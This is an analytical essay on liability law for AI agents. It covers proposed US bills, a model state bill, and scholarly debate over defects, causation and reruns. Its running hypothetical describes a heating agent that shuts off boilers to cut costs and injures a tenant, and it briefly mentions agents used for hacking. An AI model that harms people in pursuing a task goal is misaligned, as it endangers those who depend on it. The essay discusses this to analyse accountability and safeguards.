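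The bill's sponsors argue that liability would encourage companies to design their systems safely rather than rush them to market, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Josh Hawley's office. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) replies that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. That seems overstated for the design rules, which mostly require a claimant to prove a reasonable alternative design, as many states already do. Critics have a better point about timing, because the bill would cover new lawsuits over harm that happened before it became law, and developers can't redesign products they have already sold.

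The rule that makes deployers pay an absent developer's share is harsh. A landlord who had followed every instruction could owe a tenant the full award for a hidden defect, with a right to reimbursement from a bankrupt developer. The best justification for the rule is that a deployer can choose its supplier and the tenant can't. The rule would give landlords a reason to avoid developers that might be hard to sue.

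The bill's prospects are uncertain. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that President Trump ordered a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI in December 2025, and that the administration might see the bill as conflicting with that policy. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes similar rules for deployers in a discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026.

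### A model bill for the states

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published a bill that has no legal force until a state legislature adopts it. *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis) would treat the most capable general-purpose models as products and their developers as manufacturers. If a model was defective, any developer, distributor or deployer whose conduct was a legal cause of the harm could be jointly and severally liable.

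Responsibility as the manufacturer would pass to another business only if that business had substantially altered the model in a way the developer couldn't reasonably foresee, and the alteration had caused the harm. The developer would have to prove both. Routine fine-tuning, prompts and ordinary settings wouldn't count as substantial alterations, so the developer would still be the manufacturer after the landlord used the off switch.

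The landlord could still be jointly liable as a deployer. To divide the loss between the landlord and the developer, a court would consider how far each had caused the harm and contributed to the defect, what each knew about the model's behaviour, and how closely each one's actions were connected to the harm. The developer had far more information, but the landlord's decision came much closer to the accident. The developer could claim the landlord's share through the court but not through an indemnity, because the bill would void any contract that required someone else in the supply chain to cover a frontier developer's liability under the bill.

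The main argument for this, given in the bill's findings, is that developers control the design, the training data and the test results, yet use contracts to shift liability onto businesses that can barely test the model. This is a strong reason to void those indemnities but a weaker one to make the same businesses jointly liable, since a small deployer could end up paying for a defect it had no means of finding. The bill reduces this risk by making each business liable only "to the extent" that its conduct was a legal cause of the harm. But a deployer could read those words as limiting its liability to its own share, so they raise the same doubt as the wording of the AI LEAD Act.

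Like California's AB 316, the model bill would also rule out the defence that the AI acted autonomously.

### The Senate proposal on hacking

The newest Senate proposal, which has not become law, would make the operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced the bill in response to incidents like the attack on Hugging Face.

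The proposed AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the main US federal law against hacking. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes separate tests for operators and developers. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking.

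On that description, it would be much easier to hold a developer liable than a deployer. The leading developers test their models' hacking ability, so they could hardly deny knowing about it, and most disputes would be about whether their safeguards were reasonable. A deployer that never checked what its agent was doing might escape liability because it didn't know. The description doesn't cover how a court would divide the loss when both are liable.

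At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Senator Hawley argued that agents are products and that whoever makes them recklessly should pay for the damage, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports. Other Republicans on the panel mostly stressed the need to keep up with China. That is a reason to limit the total burden on AI companies, but it doesn't help decide whether a developer or its customer should bear a given loss. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, raised the problem of proving intent under hacking laws and urged Congress to make developers strictly liable.

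A law about hacking would not help the tenant, but Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act of October 2026 might, because it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

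## Do the tests work for software that learns and varies?

Courts developed the tests for defects and carelessness in cases about lathes, loaders and cars, which do much the same thing every time. An AI agent may respond differently to the same instruction under the same conditions, and its developer may have changed it between uses. Several scholars doubt that the tests work for such software. Some of their objections concern only product liability, while others would apply to almost any rule that makes someone pay for an agent's mistakes.

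### Every program has errors

*Crashworthy Code* (Choi, 2019) argues that failures are statistically inevitable in complex software, so a developer shouldn't be liable merely because its code failed. In Choi's view, making developers pay for every failure would delay useful machines without improving their software. The same argument applies to agents, because if all of them sometimes make mistakes, a mistake alone can't show which ones are defective.

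Ignoring such failures doesn't solve the problem either. As a Jotwell review of Choi's article points out, a self-driving lawn mower that runs over someone's foot looks much like older kinds of physical accidents.

Choi's solution comes from the law on cars. In the late 1960s, American courts began to hold carmakers liable for unsafe designs that injured people during a crash, even if the design had not caused the crash. Terri Soule made this kind of claim against General Motors, since a skidding Datsun had started the accident. Choi would similarly ask whether a developer had limited the damage from inevitable failures. The heating agent could have had a separate check that turned the boilers back on whenever a flat fell below 15 degrees, whatever the agent had decided. A jury could assess the lack of that check without understanding the model.

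This approach works best when harm develops slowly. A flat takes hours to become dangerously cold, but a payment may become irreversible within seconds, so in payment cases a court would also have to consider prevention.

How hard errors are to find also matters, and that changes over time. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* cites Anthropic's report that one of its 2026 models had found thousands of serious flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. A developer that could have used such a model to check its own code has a weaker excuse for missing a flaw than it would have had in 2019.

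### Safer than what?

If some errors are acceptable, a court needs something to compare them with. Suppose one developer's agents make 100,000 heating decisions a year and get 0.1 percent wrong, while human caretakers would get 0.3 percent wrong and a rival's agent gets 0.05 percent wrong. The developer could cut its error rate to 0.02 percent by adding a check that costs 50,000 euros a year. Each error costs 1,000 euros on average.

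| Compared with | Errors a year | Is this agent, with 100 errors, defective? | Effect on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human caretakers | 300 | No | No legal reason to improve |
| The rival's agent | 50 | Yes | Must match the market leader or leave |
| The same agent with the check | 20 | Yes | Must add safeguards that are worth their cost |

The human comparison is attractive because replacing the caretakers prevents 200 errors a year. But it would let the developer leave out a check that costs 50,000 euros and prevents 80,000 euros of harm. The comparison can also be hard to make. Herbosch points out that nobody may have recorded how well people did the job, and that matching them may not be good enough as AI improves.

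A single error rate can mislead too, because some mistakes are much worse than others. Leaving the heating on all night wastes money, while turning it off may injure someone. If 60 of the agent's 100 errors were dangerous shutdowns, but only 30 of the caretakers' 300 were, the agent would have made a third as many mistakes as the caretakers but twice as many dangerous ones.

If courts decided every case by comparing an agent with its rivals, only the best agent on the market would be safe from liability. Cheaper agents could disappear even if they were much safer than a human caretaker. Herbosch doesn't think falling behind a competitor proves carelessness, and notes that one system rarely beats another at everything. The EU directive sensibly lets a court consider the existence of a better product, but the court can't find a defect on that basis alone.

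Comparing the agent with a safer version of itself is closest to the American risk-utility test, and is the best way to decide whether the design was defective. It also doesn't require the agent to be perfect. Once the developer has added the check, another safeguard that halved the remaining 20 errors would save 10,000 euros, so the developer could leave it out if it cost 30,000. But after an accident, a claimant can nearly always think of one more safeguard. Jurors would also have to count the errors that a safeguard adds, such as turning a leaking boiler back on.

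The human error rate is still useful as a minimum standard. Herbosch would let claimants propose using no AI as the alternative design, which could matter for an agent that erred in 0.5 percent of decisions. American courts may resist this because they have been reluctant to condemn whole types of product. The human error rate is also a natural measure of the landlord's conduct, because the landlord was choosing between an agent and a caretaker.

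### When nobody can find the design choice

An agent's behaviour depends partly on chance and changes with its circumstances. Mukherjee and Chang argue that this mixes human and machine contributions so thoroughly that nobody can trace the result to a person's choice. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) describes the resulting problem of how to prove a defect in a network of billions or trillions of inscrutable numbers. If the tenant can't identify the choice that led the agent to put savings ahead of warmth, it seems impossible to name a better one.

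But the tenant doesn't have to explain the agent's inner workings. Ramakrishnan observes that courts decide whether an employer trained or supervised a worker badly without first understanding how the human brain works. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, similarly argue that courts can apply the standards of reasonable conduct and defective design without asking how an AI system reached its decision. Mukherjee and Chang's own solution is also to examine what people can observe, including an agent's safeguards.

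This answers the objection for safeguards outside the model, such as a lock. The objection is harder to answer for training, but the developer's training method can count as a design even if nobody understands how it produces the model's behavior. Ramakrishnan explains that developers can now substantially control a model by training it on examples of good responses and by writing principles that help generate its training data. The tenant could propose adding a principle, such as never cutting off heat to an occupied building without asking. Engineers could train a second version with that principle and run both versions through the same 1,000 simulated nights. If shutdowns fell from 40 to 2 and the agent's other work didn't suffer, the tenant would have a convincing alternative design.

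The tenant probably couldn't afford that experiment, and the developer may be the only one able to run it. The objection is therefore strongest as a complaint about access to evidence, and it applies to negligence claims as much as to product liability claims.

### Is bad data like a bad bolt?

In America, only manufacturing defects carry fully strict liability, so it matters whether a fault lies in a product's design or in how it was made. This is usually clear with a truck. The distinction is less clear with an AI model, because training both designs the model and makes it.

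Herbosch describes a broad and a narrow definition of the product. The broad one includes the training process, so poor data are part of a poor design. The narrow one covers only the finished set of numbers and calculations that turns an input into an action. The data are then a raw material, like the steel in a bolt, and flawed data can be a manufacturing defect. Herbosch favours treating flawed data this way because of the incentives that strict liability creates.

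A manufacturing defect can affect every unit of a product. A bad batch of steel can weaken every bolt a factory makes in a month, and each bolt still departs from the plan. Suppose the developer's plan required accurate labels, but a contractor labelled thousands of records of frozen flats as safe shutdowns. That looks like a manufacturing defect, even though every copy of the agent learned from the same records.

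The comparison fails if the developer never tried to collect records of freezing nights, because the data then match the plan and the plan is at fault. It also fails if the agent predicted the cold correctly but turned off the heating anyway, because there may be no bad record. Herbosch accepts that data are only one source of errors.

Deciding whether data are "inadequate" also brings back the design test, because it depends on what better data would have cost and how many accidents they would have prevented. Herbosch's argument is therefore strongest for data that fail to meet the developer's own specification. Extending it to all inadequate data would change the law, and legislators could make that change more openly by imposing strict liability on developers.

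### The perfection tax

In July 2026, the law professor Mark Geistfeld warned that the American definition of a manufacturing defect could penalise developers for adding safeguards. An airbag's maker intends it to inflate in response to particular physical triggers. If it does so and the passenger is hurt anyway, it hasn't malfunctioned. But developers typically give an AI safety measure a goal, such as "do not crash". The 1998 Restatement defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from what the maker intended, so any crash would count as one. Under this "perfection tax", as Geistfeld calls it, the developer would be strictly liable for every harm the safeguard was supposed to prevent, however well it usually worked.

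Suppose an agent without a safety filter injures 100 people a year, at a cost of 100,000 euros each, but only two of them can prove that the agent should have had a filter. The developer pays 200,000 euros. It then adds a filter that prevents 95 of the injuries. The five people still injured can all win by showing that the filter failed, so the developer pays 500,000 euros even though injuries have fallen by 95%.

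If all 100 people could prove that leaving out the filter was a defect, the developer would owe 10 million euros without it and would have a strong reason to add it. The tax is therefore most harmful when it is hard to prove that a missing safeguard is a defect, as it often will be with AI.

Geistfeld proposes returning to what he considers the original meaning of section 402A, under which a product would be defective if it malfunctioned in a way that frustrated consumers' expectations of safety. Consumers who have received an adequate warning don't expect a safeguard to eliminate every risk, so one failure of a good filter wouldn't necessarily be a malfunction.

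This would remove the tax, but it could leave bystanders worse off. The landlord received a warning about the agent, while the tenant expected the heating to work. It is also hard to establish what consumers expect of unfamiliar technology, as Harcourt discovered in her case against Tesla.

A court could avoid the tax more simply by treating a filter's tested performance as part of its design. A filter designed to stop 95 percent of dangerous shutdowns would then still be working as designed if it missed one of the other 5 percent. A developer couldn't protect itself just by setting a low target, because the tenant could still argue that a better filter was available at a reasonable cost. If courts treat most harmful behaviour as a matter of design, as Herbosch expects, the tax will rarely arise. The EU directive largely avoids the tax because it doesn't define a defect by what the manufacturer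 intended.

### Foreseeable in general, unforeseeable in detail

As with misuse, each side can describe an agent's error narrowly or broadly. The developer will say the agent found a strange way to cut bills on one particular night, and the tenant will reply that everyone knows agents make mistakes.

Mukherjee and Chang worry that the first kind of description will usually prevail, because an agent's autonomy hides what the people behind it could have foreseen. Herbosch replies that the law requires only that the category of harm be foreseeable. In his view, current systems perform specific tasks with easily identifiable dangers, such as a car crash or a misread scan. He accepts that this could change as agents become more autonomous. For general-purpose agents, it largely has changed. The developer in the heating case may not have known that a customer would connect its agent to boilers.

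A court could choose the most specific description of the failure that a careful developer could have acted on before the accident. "Agents make mistakes" is too broad, because the only way to act on it is not to sell agents. A description of exactly what happened that night is too narrow, because a developer could build a lock without knowing that much detail. "An agent told to save money may switch off equipment that people depend on" is specific enough for a developer to know what to test and what safeguard to add.

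A lock on dangerous actions also reduces the burden of testing, because it protects people in situations that nobody has tested. Herbosch notes that the victim of a self-driving car crash may have to show that the developer should have tested for that scenario, and that testing every scenario could be prohibitively expensive.

The problem arises in negligence as well as product liability, and even the American rule on abnormally dangerous activities requires a foreseeable risk. It matters less under the directive, which refers to foreseeable use.

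### Which version caused the accident?

A broken lathe can be kept as evidence until the trial, but a developer may replace an agent within weeks. Strict liability in America normally requires that the defect existed when the product left the seller, which is harder to prove if a customer has trained the agent further. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) quotes a California judge in a social media case who thought that product liability assumed a product to be "a static thing".

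Sharkey disagrees, because manufacturers already have duties after a sale. Under the 1998 Restatement, they may have to warn customers about serious dangers they discover later. In *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries*, the US Supreme Court held that a manufacturer could have a duty to warn about asbestos in parts that another company had added to its turbines. Sharkey concludes that AI developers can't test a model before release and then ignore the dangers that appear once people use it.

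A duty to warn is weaker than a duty to repair, though. For an agent that runs on the developer's servers, it would be simpler to treat the version in use on the night of the accident as the product. The tenant's lawyers would then need that version, along with its instructions, permissions and memory, and the forecast and boiler readings it received.

### Running the night again

Even with all of that, a rerun may turn out differently, because language models usually choose their words partly by chance. One rerun proves little, so experts would need to estimate how often the agent fails. If the agent shut off the boilers in 30 of 1,000 reruns, the accident was clearly not a freak event.

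A clean set of reruns is weaker evidence than it sounds. If an agent doesn't fail in $n$ independent runs, its true failure rate could, with 95 percent confidence, still be as high as about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 clean reruns, the rate could therefore be 0.3 percent, three times that of the agent in the earlier example. The developer would need about 3,000 clean reruns to show that the rate was below 0.1 percent.

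The tenant must also show that the developer's failing, and not the errors that remain in any good agent, caused the injury. Suppose the agent errs at rate $r_1$, but would have erred at the lower rate $r_0$ if the developer had tested it properly. If testing would only have removed errors, the chance that it would have prevented this one is

$$\frac{r_1 - r_0}{r_1}$$

If proper testing would have cut the rate from 0.3 to 0.1 percent, the chance that poor testing caused the injury is two thirds. The tenant has shown that causation is more likely than not and can recover the full 100,000 euros. If it would have cut the rate from 0.15 to 0.1 percent, the chance is one third and the tenant recovers nothing, although the developer's carelessness causes a third of such injuries.

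Herbosch suggests borrowing from medical malpractice law, under which some courts compensate patients for losing a chance of a better result. The tenant would then receive a third of the loss, about 33,000 euros. Ramakrishnan thinks courts may not need a new rule, because they already relax the proof of causation when a defendant was clearly careless. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that it can be enough proof of causation if an act was wrongful because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happened.

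Hindsight makes these judgments harder. An agent's records might contain 10,000 unusual decisions, only one of which was followed by an injury. A juror who knows about the injury will see that entry as a warning the developer should have noticed. The court in *Barker* deliberately let jurors use hindsight about a design's dangers, but in a negligence case they are supposed to judge what the developer could reasonably have known. They could do this more fairly if they saw the developer's error rates and test results from before the accident, and how many similar entries were not followed by an injury.

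Herbosch considers accurate logs part of careful development, and expects a developer without them to struggle to prove it was careful. But Ramakrishnan points out that a company might release its model for anyone to download partly to avoid having records of how people use it, since without them it is harder to prove that the model contributed to a cyberattack. Courts can counter this incentive by holding missing records against whoever should have kept them, as Yao proposes and the directive's presumptions partly allow.

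### Would another rule work better?

Judging developers only under negligence law would remove the problem of classifying bad data and the perfection tax, because both come from product liability's categories. It would also avoid the argument over whether an agent is a product. But a court would still have to decide how many errors were acceptable and what the developer could have foreseen. Those questions would largely disappear if developers had to pay for every injury their agents caused, but victims would still need evidence that the agent caused the injury.

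Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, mainly because it covers harm from AI systems that nobody has sold. For example, a thief might steal a dangerous model from a developer that stored it carelessly, or a developer's own sales agent might encourage a stranger's violent delusions. He also thinks that jury instructions on design defects focus jurors on the finished product rather than on how the developer tested and protected it. Slashdot's *Can AI Developers Be Held Liable for Negligence?* quotes a similar argument from Choi, who favours negligence because it focuses scrutiny on the people who build and manage AI systems.

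The main drawback is that victims have to prove carelessness. Ramakrishnan would therefore let a case go to a jury based on the agent's behaviour alone if that behaviour resembled a crime or clearly violated legitimate expectations of safety. This would help the tenant more than the existing malfunction rule does.

Sharkey has more confidence in product liability, which has already adapted to cars and mass production. She also values lawsuits because they bring out information. Drug companies keep learning about side effects after a drug goes on sale, and the threat of lawsuits gives them a reason to investigate and disclose those risks. Ramakrishnan fears that the same threat will discourage AI developers from doing so, because a company that investigates a danger creates proof that it knew about it. Sharkey's example depends partly on the US drug regulator, which requires trials before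 a drug is sold and new warnings afterwards. American AI developers have no comparable regulator. Both scholars want government oversight before release as well as lawsuits afterwards, so they disagree less than their preferred legal rules suggest.

Herbosch also believes that existing law can cope with agents, though he argues more that it has the right tools than that it already produces the right results. He wants substantial adjustments. Ideally, developers would be strictly liable for the harm their agents cause unless the harm resulted from a deployer's informed choice or the agent brought large benefits to the rest of society.

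Another option is enterprise liability, under which a business pays for the harm its activity causes even if no one proves a defect or carelessness. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would decide where to use it based on what kind of risk remains, who can reduce it and who can insure it. Logue rejects it for AI financial advisers because a market crash hurts all their clients at once and is uninsurable. Scattered boiler accidents look much more insurable, although a faulty update could turn off thousands of boilers on the same night.

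Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict enterprise liability could make insurance against injury so expensive that the rule harms the people it is meant to protect. Ramakrishnan's separate objection concerns catastrophes. A company that would go bankrupt after causing a trillion dollars of damage loses no more by causing five trillion, so strict liability gives it no reason to choose the less destructive of two equally likely disasters, whereas under negligence it might escape liability by taking more care.

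Abraham and Sharkey reject the search for a single rule and would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or special legislation depending on how the AI is used. This is the most persuasive position, because a court can judge a boiler controller by its safeguards and error rate much more easily than it can judge a conversation. It will be hardest to apply to general-purpose agents, because the same agent may control a boiler and give medical advice.
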